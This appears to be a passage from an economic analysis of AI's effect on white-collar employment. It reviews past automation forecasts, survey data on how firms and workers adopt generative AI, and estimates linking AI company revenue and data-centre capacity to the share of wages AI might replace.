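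McKinsey's $15 trillion covers factory, restaurant and farm work as well as office work, so it isn't half of the $30 trillion white-collar wage bill. McKinsey didn't expect workers to lose that much pay, because it assumed displaced workers would find other jobs.

In 2023, after generative AI appeared, McKinsey raised its estimate, saying that technology could automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of working time. It also moved its midpoint estimate for when half of all work would be automated from 2055, the date it had given six years earlier, to about 2045, with a range of 2030 to 2060. McKinsey moved the date because AI had learned to handle language sooner than its analysts expected. It is too early to know whether either date is right.

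### Offshoring, radiologists and bank tellers

In 2007, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder made a similar estimate for offshoring. He read the O*NET descriptions of occupations, scored each by his own judgment, and concluded that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs, or roughly 30 to 40 million, could move abroad within a decade or two. But US employers added about 13 million jobs between 2007 and 2019. Some work did move, and India's IT and business services industry now employs 5 to 6 million people, though they serve clients all over the world.

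Blinder, like Frey and Osborne, was estimating what could happen. US firms have long been able to hire capable people online for much less than they pay at home, yet they have kept most of their office jobs in the US. This is a reason to doubt that employers will replace staff with AI remote workers as soon as they can. AI could still spread further than offshoring did, since it can cost far less than even a low-paid worker.

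In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. AI has become good at finding many problems in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about reading images.

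Anyone who predicted in the 1970s that machines would replace bank tellers was wrong for over 30 years and then largely right. The economist James Bessen found that as cash machines spread, the number of tellers needed in the average US urban branch fell 35 percent, from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas, and the total number of tellers in these branches fell only about 7 percent (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). After 2010, customers moved to banking on their phones, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by more than a third.

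### An occupation that nearly vanished

AT&T had about 350,000 telephone operators in the late 1940s. The whole United States now has only a few thousand. Broady and colleagues report that the number of operators fell by 17 percent between 2019 and 2024.

Demand for phone calls grew enormously over those decades, but this didn't save the operators' jobs, because a call that the customer dialled needed no operator. A new bank branch, by contrast, still needed some tellers. Cheaper service protects employment only if each extra sale still requires some human work.

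Even here the change was slow, and AT&T converted its last manual exchange only in 1978.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He finds that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

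| What the forecast measured | Who made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
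| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were more accurate for measures closer to the economy. The FrontierMath score was already almost three times Todd's forecast months before the deadline. Use of AI at work was 1.4 times the typical forecast, and revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

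Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. He wasn't sure that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the early scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a very low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

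Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger is harsher, counting four of the five well-known forecasts it has settled as misses, including Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. But it selects the most prominent predictions and scores them by their deadlines, so a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs has a deadline of 2030.

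### Whether there is a pattern

Many of the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk grew, while AI soon became capable of work they considered safe. They expected creative and social skills to hold back automation for a decade or two, and gave writers a 3.8 percent chance of automation and mathematicians 4.7 percent. ChatGPT appeared nine years after their study. Broady and colleagues describe one experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones, and another in which language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. Fortune (2023) reported that Frey and Osborne were asking whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects on employment.

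There is fairly strong evidence, from almost a century of predictions about several technologies, that forecasts of job loss run too high. But some of that evidence comes from treating estimates of what machines could do as forecasts of what employers would do. Alarming predictions are also better known than cautious ones, which makes the average forecast look less accurate than it was.

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's abilities is strong only for recent years. In 1965 Simon, who had been right about routine jobs, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. AI researchers repeatedly overpromised in the following decades. Todd's results cover 18 months of unusually fast progress, so they are weak evidence of whether forecasters would also underestimate progress in a slower period.

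### AI that covers most office tasks

Cash machines, spreadsheets and booking websites each took over part of a job. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, call past forecasts of job loss "directionally right but temporally wrong" and argue that AI agents will break the pattern because they can complete a whole sequence of tasks. In their example, an agent closes a company's monthly accounts at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person corrects the errors of fifty such agents. If each agent does one bookkeeper's work, 98 of every 100 bookkeeping jobs disappear, or 80 if one person can review only five agents.

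This argument is stronger than the risk score that Gupta and Kumar build on it. The score relies on assumed adoption rates and on searching task descriptions for words such as "negotiate". It puts judges among the more exposed occupations, though even they remain well below the paper's threshold for high risk in 2030.

Telephone operators' jobs disappeared because machines took over nearly all of the work. AI took over only some of radiologists' work, so they kept their jobs. The small job losses after 2013 mostly reflect technology that does part of a job, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do nearly all of one. Displaced operators could move into other office jobs, but AI might take over those jobs too.

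The record is a better guide to timing. Employers took decades to replace people even when a machine could do almost the whole job, so forecasts of mass job losses within a few years deserve considerable doubt if they are based only on what AI can do. But AI may spread faster than automatic telephone switching did, because most offices already have the equipment it needs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US office and administrative support jobs to fall by 3.9 percent, or about 762,000, between 2024 and 2034. Wynne and Derr consider its past projections fairly accurate, but the Bureau assumes that technology will keep raising productivity at about the historical pace. If AI soon takes over most of the tasks in these jobs, the Bureau's past accuracy will be a poor guide to the next ten years.

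## Why firms adopt AI more slowly than it improves

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026. The share of US working hours in which people use generative AI grew far more slowly, from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent in mid-2026, according to the FRED Blog.

### How far adoption has gone

Adoption figures vary widely because some count businesses and others count workers or hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25 percent of US business establishments use AI. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, but only 32 percent used it at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily.

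Large employers explain part of the gap between the share of businesses that use AI and the share of workers who do. A large firm that adopts AI counts as only one business but employs many workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in a business function around the start of 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Staff also start using AI on their own. Workers used it for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, sometimes without a formal decision by the firm.

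Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. On that definition, adoption rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to about 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, a researcher at the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20 percent over the following six months. Much of that jump came from the new wording, unlike the rise since then to 25 percent.

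Effects on profit are less common. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 37 percent credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, far above the Census figure. Large organisations explain little of the gap, because McKinsey's numbers imply that more than 80 percent of surveyed organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue also used AI. The respondents are therefore a poor guide to US businesses in general. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, so the share that profits from it must be well below 37 percent.

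### The survey of generative AI at work

The most detailed evidence on what people use AI for comes from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They matched each worker's job title to an occupation and listed that occupation's ten most important activities from O*NET. Workers ticked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

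By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call its adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used it, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks had an adoption rate above 50 percent. The highest rates, about 61 percent, were for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports.

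In May, workers in the survey used generative AI in 6.3 percent of all working hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of total hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). By their estimate, each hour of using AI saved about 21 minutes, so work that would have taken 81 minutes took 60. This 26 percent saving is very close to the 27 percent that Acemoglu took from early experiments.

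These shares can be applied to the $30 trillion wage bill if a share of hours equals the same share of pay, only white-collar workers use AI, and the rest of the world uses it as much as the United States. White-collar workers receive 74.2 percent of US wages, so they would be using AI during 8.5 percent of their paid time, worth about $2.5 trillion, and saving 3 percent, worth $0.9 trillion. Employers still pay for the time saved unless they cut jobs, hours or pay. The survey's 6.3 percent is more than four times Anthropic's mid-2026 estimate of 1.4 percent of US work, probably because the survey counts the time a person spends using AI, even if the AI contributes little.

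Workers have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI, so estimates of the time saved are rough. The survey's figures imply a little over two hours a week for each person who uses AI. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings. A quarter of recent users said they saved less than an hour, and 31 percent said one to two hours. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work*, report savings of 11 hours a week. That survey comes from Glean, which sells workplace AI, and its figure is too far from those of the two national surveys to use for the whole workforce.

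Bick and colleagues also compared actual AI use with the use they would expect from the 2023 exposure labels, giving full weight to tasks that need added software. Exposure explained about half of the differences in use between occupations. The table shows some of the largest gaps between actual and expected use.

| Occupation or task | Expected use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
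| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Prescribing medical treatments | 26% | 5% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |

Clerks use AI much less than their exposure scores suggest, while people who control their own work tend to use it more. But the survey covers only what workers knowingly do with AI. If a bank's chatbot answers a customer without involving staff, no teller reports it. The figures for clerical work may therefore omit some of the automation that matters most for wages.

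### What holds firms back

Reorganising work probably takes longest. If AI helps an analyst finish a report on Monday instead of Wednesday, but the committee that reads it meets on Friday, the firm gains little until it changes the committee's schedule or gives the analyst more to do. In the McKinsey survey, 6 percent of respondents credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how work passes between people and systems, compared with a quarter of the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the more successful group had just 92 people and well-managed companies may be better at both redesign and profit.

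Most employees haven't seen such changes. Gallup found that only 14 percent of those whose employers had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

AI also needs access to company data. It can't estimate the cost of a building project if last year's invoices are in a system it can't open, or if only the site manager knows why a supplier was late. Bick and colleagues found that 11 percent of people who estimate project costs use AI for it, compared with an expected 28 percent, and suggest that access to company data may be one reason. In a survey described in the Miami Herald, most employees spent more than six hours a week managing their chatbots. Paul Leonardi, one of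 the researchers behind the Glean report, attributes this time to correcting AI's work and gathering the files and unwritten knowledge it needs.

An AI agent that can open more records can also leak or damage more of them. A firm that limits access to reduce this risk makes the AI less useful. Checking AI's work should become less of a burden as AI improves. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, managers would accept 95 percent of AI's answers to 90-minute text tasks without edits by about 2028. Some work would still need checking then, because one wrong answer in twenty is too many for payroll or tax.

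Liability and licensing can slow adoption until legislators, regulators or insurers change their rules, however good AI becomes. Few people use AI to prescribe treatments, and only 4 percent of those who evaluate patients' conditions use it for that. By contrast, half of the people who do legal research use AI for it, even though lawyers also need licences and answer for their mistakes. This is presumably because a lawyer can check a precedent before relying on it. Licensing therefore seems to limit the use of AI to make decisions more than its use to prepare them.

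Buying AI also takes time, because a large company may need approval from its legal, security and finance departments. Census data give an indirect measure of the delay between planning to use AI and using it. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares firms' plans with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. In the latest figures, use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted. Firms now generally seem to start using AI within about six months when they plan to, though this may mean only a few subscriptions.

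Running costs can then limit how much firms use AI. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had restricted AI use for this reason. The price per unit of AI output has fallen, but companies' consumption has grown faster, especially in programming.

There is less direct evidence of staff resistance. Bick and colleagues found that the task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding each worker's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44 percent. Workers therefore differ widely in whether they use AI for the same task, but the reason could be reluctance, lack of skill or an employer's ban. Experience seems to increase use. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, although keen users may have started sooner.

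Employers could speed up adoption. Gallup found that at organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. But only 26 percent of all employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI. Poor management may therefore explain as much of the delay as resistance does. Among firms with fewer than five employees, the obstacle is often more basic. Nearly 82 percent of them told the Census Bureau that AI was "not applicable" to their business, according to JBizNews.

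A firm's wage bill can fall later than it adopts AI. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm might automate part of a department's work in a good year and keep the staff until sales fall.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

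The best-known example of such a delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened the first central generating stations in the early 1880s. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor, because they could arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others. But these changes often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still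 worked. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

A company that gives every employee a chatbot but changes nothing else is at a similar stage to the factory with one large motor. The comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" view, but offices can change their procedures without waiting for a building to wear out.

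Official statistics can make the early period of adoption look even worse than it is, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms adopt a major new technology, they also invest in training, new procedures and better records. Statisticians count the time workers spend on this as a cost but mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first and rises above it later, when the investment pays off.

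Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce services worth $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year preparing the firm's records and procedures for AI.

| | Services sold | Value of new procedures, not counted | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| Year of preparation | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| Afterwards | $11.5 million | $0 | $115,000 |

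Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 28 percent. If the procedures are worth what they cost, true productivity stays flat and then rises by 15 percent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment in computers and software would raise the level of US productivity in 2017 by 15.9 percent.

Small gains today could be the start of a J-curve that leads to large gains later, or they could mean that AI isn't much use. The second possibility is why Patel suspects that people cite slow adoption to excuse weak capability. In the example, the $1 million is worth something only if the new procedures eventually work. McKinsey's unchanged 37 percent is consistent with either explanation.

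### Why the lag may be shorter this time

Workers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers. About a quarter of US workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and just under half did in 1993. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, 45 percent used generative AI at work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper from the same survey, found that overall use, at work and at home, had also spread faster than internet use.

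Even when firms adopt a technology quickly, productivity may not rise quickly. Computers were common in offices by the late 1980s, but US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. People who use generative AI in a given week use it for only about a sixth of their working time, on average.

The lag may be shorter because software suppliers can add AI to the email, spreadsheet and accounting programs firms already have. Firms then don't need to buy and install a separate system. Staff may also use the AI without thinking of it as AI, which is partly why Bick and colleagues consider their adoption figures a lower bound. But adding AI to an accounting program doesn't change the order in which work is done or who is responsible for it.

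Agents can also do some of the integration themselves. An agent can write the code to connect two old systems, which once required programmers, or operate both programs through their ordinary screens. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents could build it. But an agent can't decide which records it may see or who is responsible for its mistakes. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22 percent, although they should have fewer old systems to connect. This suggests that a lack of money, expertise or a clear use for agents holds back many smaller firms more than technical integration does.

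New firms don't have to reorganise. An accounting firm founded today can arrange its work around AI from the start, just as the owner of a new factory in the 1920s could arrange machines around electric motors. But the new firm still has to win clients and earn their trust. If such firms took 3 percent of their rivals' remaining business each year, they would have about a quarter of the market after ten years. At 10 percent a year they would have nearly two thirds, though established firms would probably change before losing that much.

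These forces have not yet produced a sharp acceleration in the hours data. The share of hours in which people use generative AI has grown by roughly 30 percent a year since 2024. At that rate, it would be about two and a half times as high by the start of 2030. That is closer to Anthropic's modest scenario, which requires AI use to nearly triple by then, than to its substantial scenario, which requires it to rise more than eightfold. But the survey would miss a change led by agents, because an agent that works overnight adds nothing to the hours a person spends using AI.

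### Lower-income countries

Employers in poorer countries have less reason to adopt AI quickly because wages are lower. On the labour income estimates behind the $30 trillion figure, a $240-a-year subscription costs as much as about seven hours of an average white-collar worker's time in a high-income country, and about 40 hours elsewhere. Poor internet access and paper records also slow adoption. A worker with a phone and a good connection can still start using a chatbot as soon as anyone else, so individual use may spread well before firms reorganise. Slower adoption in these countries has a limited effect on the global total, since most white-collar pay is in high-income countries.

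## What AI revenue and prices imply about wages replaced

Firms may be getting little out of AI because they are slow to reorganise, or because AI still can't do enough of the work. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI isn't capable enough, citing how little AI companies earn.

Patel argues that an AI as able as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and bad hires are expensive. The AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who liked one copy could order more. Patel cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy right away. If AI were that good, Patel reasons, employers would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, since knowledge workers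 earn tens of trillions. AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about ten thousand times too small.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. A biologist told him that she spends time judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training process for every task like this would cost more than it saved. A person can learn the task from a little feedback. Patel adds that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so an AI that matches the median worker is worth less than the comparison suggests.

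Patel's argument is convincing for an AI that can do everything an employee does, because an employer could put it into an existing job without reorganising anything. Current AI does only part of most jobs, so a firm has to work out who does the rest. Low revenue can therefore reflect both weak capability and slow adoption. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter post, predicts that revenue will keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, as more people start using them. If so, slow adoption partly explains low revenue, though Patel treats it as an excuse.

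Patel also assumes that employers would pay AI companies close to what they pay workers, but competition can push the price of AI work far below the wage. Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of SemiAnalysis, told him in a 2026 conversation, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that a million extra software engineers would lower the cost of a software engineer.

### Revenue in late 2026

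The gap between AI revenue and white-collar wages was never as large as Patel said. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion, a thousandth of the $30 trillion wage bill. The gap has narrowed a good deal since.

| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | $30 trillion divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 1,000 |
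| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 290 |
| Latest, as reported | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 230 |
| Latest, on Anthropic's accounting method | $70 billion | $81 billion | $151 billion | 200 |

The latest OpenAI figure, for the end of November, is from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Anthropic's, for 31 October, is from its filing to go public, which Ehsan (2026) covers in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one strong month can inflate the result. The third-quarter revenue in its ordinary accounts works out at about $68 billion a year, close to the $71 billion Ehsan calculates for the end of September using Anthropic's method.

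The last row of the table adjusts for a difference in accounting. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method. This method is better for a comparison with wages because the customer pays the full $100 either way.

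Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. Two of them are already at about $150 billion. An estimate cited by You and Bye had the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year in August.

### From revenue to wages replaced

Revenue depends on both the amount of work AI replaces and the price of that work:

revenue = share of wages replaced × price of AI per dollar of wages × wage bill

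In July, Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of AI revenue. If all of it came from replacing white-collar labour, and AI cost as much as that labour, AI would have replaced $100 billion ÷ $30 trillion, or 0.33 percent, of the wage bill. If AI cost a tenth as much, the share would be 3.3 percent. The next table uses the newer figure of $150 billion and allows for revenue from uses that replace no workers.

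| Price of AI per dollar of wages | All revenue replaces labour | Half does | A fifth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| $0.50 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $0.10 | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| $0.01 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Much AI revenue comes from uses that replace no one. Students and hobbyists pay for subscriptions, and OpenAI sells advertising. Dylan Patel's examples of big business customers are the trading firm Jane Street, which uses AI to make more money in the markets, and Meta, which uses it to improve its advertising algorithms. A programmer may have an agent write software that nobody would have paid a person to write. No one has published a reliable figure for how much AI revenue comes from replacing labour.

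Some labour is also replaced by AI that earns OpenAI and Anthropic nothing, such as Google's models or a free Chinese model that a company runs on its own computers. Revenue also understates AI's work when prices fall. If prices halve and usage doubles, AI does twice as much work for the same revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing attributes a loss of about $600 million in third-quarter revenue to cheaper new models and contract discounts. That was about 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue.

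The survey by Bick and colleagues offers a rough check on the price. If the rest of the world used AI as much as Americans do, the time it saved in May 2026 would be worth about $0.9 trillion a year. The two companies' $105 billion in August is about 12 cents for each dollar of time saved, so a price of ten cents is reasonable for the way people use AI now. The true price is probably higher, since other countries use AI less. A price of one cent isn't credible if all the revenue comes from replacing labour, because AI would then be doing half of all white-collar work, and people use it in less than a tenth of their paid time.

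At ten cents, current revenue is consistent with AI replacing 1 to 5 percent of white-collar labour, though workers may not have lost that much pay.

In August, the Wall Street Journal expected Anthropic to tell investors that its market was worth over $30 trillion, more than the $28.5 trillion SpaceX had claimed (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). By the formula, AI companies could earn that much from white-collar wages only if they replaced every office worker and charged as much as those workers earned.

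### What a finished project costs

The Remote Labor Index measures price more directly, because its projects have a known human cost, about $600 on average. A client who relies on AI also pays for failed attempts, so the most an accepted project could cost on average is the budget per project divided by the automation rate. For Claude Fable 5, which had a budget of $150 per project and completed 15.8 percent of projects, that maximum is $949.

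That still leaves the failed projects undone. If a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost (last column) is the AI budget plus $600 times the failure rate. In the final row, Claude Fable 5.2 is assumed to have had the same budget as Fable 5.

| Model | Budget per project | Automation rate | Cost per accepted project, at most | Cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
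| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $613 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 | $655 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $150 (assumed) | 41.3% | $363 | $502 |

With a budget of $150 a project, AI has to succeed a quarter of the time to break even. Fable 5 fell short of that rate and would have added 9 percent to the client's costs. Within months, Fable 5.2 was well above it and would have saved the client 16 percent. The real costs are probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety didn't expect most projects to use their full budgets. Checking the work would add about $11 a project if a checker paid $60 an hour took 11.4 minutes, as the original judges did.

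The saving also depends on whom AI replaces and on the task, so no single price in the formula fits all office work. The freelancers earned $20 to $24 an hour. An American employee who cost $60 an hour, including benefits, would cost about $1,730 for the average 29-hour project. Fable 5.2's $363 is 60% of the freelancer's pay but only 21% of the employee's cost. On short text tasks, where the best models have cost less than 25 cents a task, AI can be far cheaper still.

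Spread over the world's roughly 890 million white-collar workers, the $150 billion comes to about $170 each per year, or less than 70 cents per working day. By contrast, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is $600,000 a year over 250 working days.

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. Dylan Patel estimates that computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt and that the leading companies earn $30 million to $40 million from each megawatt they use to serve customers. On those figures, $2,400 of AI costs OpenAI between $600 and $1,200 to supply. OpenAI also still employs the researcher, so these figures don't measure lost wages. They do suggest that AI spending per worker could rise enormously in jobs where AI is useful enough, though few employers have work as well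 suited to AI as an AI company does.

### Whether there is enough computing power

Data centres limit how much work AI could do, however good it gets. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. The total would pass 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and reach roughly 300 a year later. The leading companies use about 40 percent of their computing to serve customers and the rest for research and training.

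Dwarkesh Patel guesses, for the sake of argument, that a gigawatt could power AI equivalent to roughly a million white-collar workers, or one kilowatt per worker. At that rate, if 40 percent of all AI computing were used for office work, it would supply the equivalent of 80 million workers at the end of 2028 and 120 million at the end of 2029. Those figures equal 9 and 13 percent of the world's white-collar workforce, or 25 and 38 percent of the number of white-collar workers in high-income countries.

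Most of this capacity would probably go to rich countries. If one gigawatt runs a million AI workers, today's revenue per megawatt comes to $30,000 to $40,000 a year for each AI worker. White-collar workers in high-income countries earn $64,000 to $82,000 on average, including benefits, so employers there would save about half. In other countries the average is $9,000 to $15,000, so an AI worker would cost two to four times as much as a person.

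The guess could easily be several times too high or too low. Dylan Patel puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2026 at just over five gigawatts. In the same conversation, Patel supposes that the company has about 10 million AI workers that year, which is closer to two million per gigawatt. He also says that the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, capacity would soon stop being the main limit on work that AI can already do. But more capable models may need more computing, and Dylan Patel expects companies to shift a growing share of their capacity to research.

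His forecast of new data centres is also optimistic. It requires about $11 trillion of investment between 2024 and 2029, some $5 trillion of it borrowed, and he expects high interest rates and local opposition to slow construction. The contracts signed so far are more modest. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, but only $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, that $451.6 billion would rent an average of 7 to 11 gigawatts over four years. Anthropic should have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026, and it would have to sign far more contracts to reach the roughly 50 that the two Patels discuss for the end of 2028.

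Limited computing also weakens the argument Dwarkesh Patel made in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than four gigawatts at the start of 2026. By his rule of thumb, with 40 percent of that serving customers, even an AI as good as any employee could have done the work of only about 1.6 million people. At $100,000 per worker, the companies would have earned $160 billion a year, about five times their actual revenue. Weak capability might explain that gap, but they could not have earned trillions without many more data centres. The $160 billion is not an exact ceiling, because scarcity might have let them charge more per worker.

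### Mayfield's forecast for 2030

Mayfield expects AI to take 20 percent of white-collar roles by 2030 and calls this a $6 trillion market. To reach $6 trillion, AI companies' revenue would have to grow 40-fold from the current $150 billion, or 2.5-fold every year until the end of 2030.

Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The reported total then rose from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. But OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November and about 20 percent below its plan, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Few companies would keep growing this fast for four more years from revenue this high. Even if they did, reaching $6 trillion would require employers to pay as much for AI as for the people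 it replaced.

Revenue is a much smaller obstacle if the $6 trillion means wages for work that AI does. If AI companies charged ten cents per dollar of those wages, they would need to earn $600 billion, four times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, which would require growth of 41 percent a year. At 50 cents, they would need $3 trillion and would have to more than double their revenue every year.

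Computing is a tighter limit. Replacing a fifth of the world's white-collar workers, about 178 million people, would take about 445 gigawatts of computing if each gigawatt serving customers replaced a million workers and 40 percent of computing served customers. That is 1.5 times what Dylan Patel's forecasts imply for the end of 2029. Replacing a fifth of white-collar workers in high-income countries would take 160 gigawatts, which the world could have in 2028 if construction goes as Patel expects.

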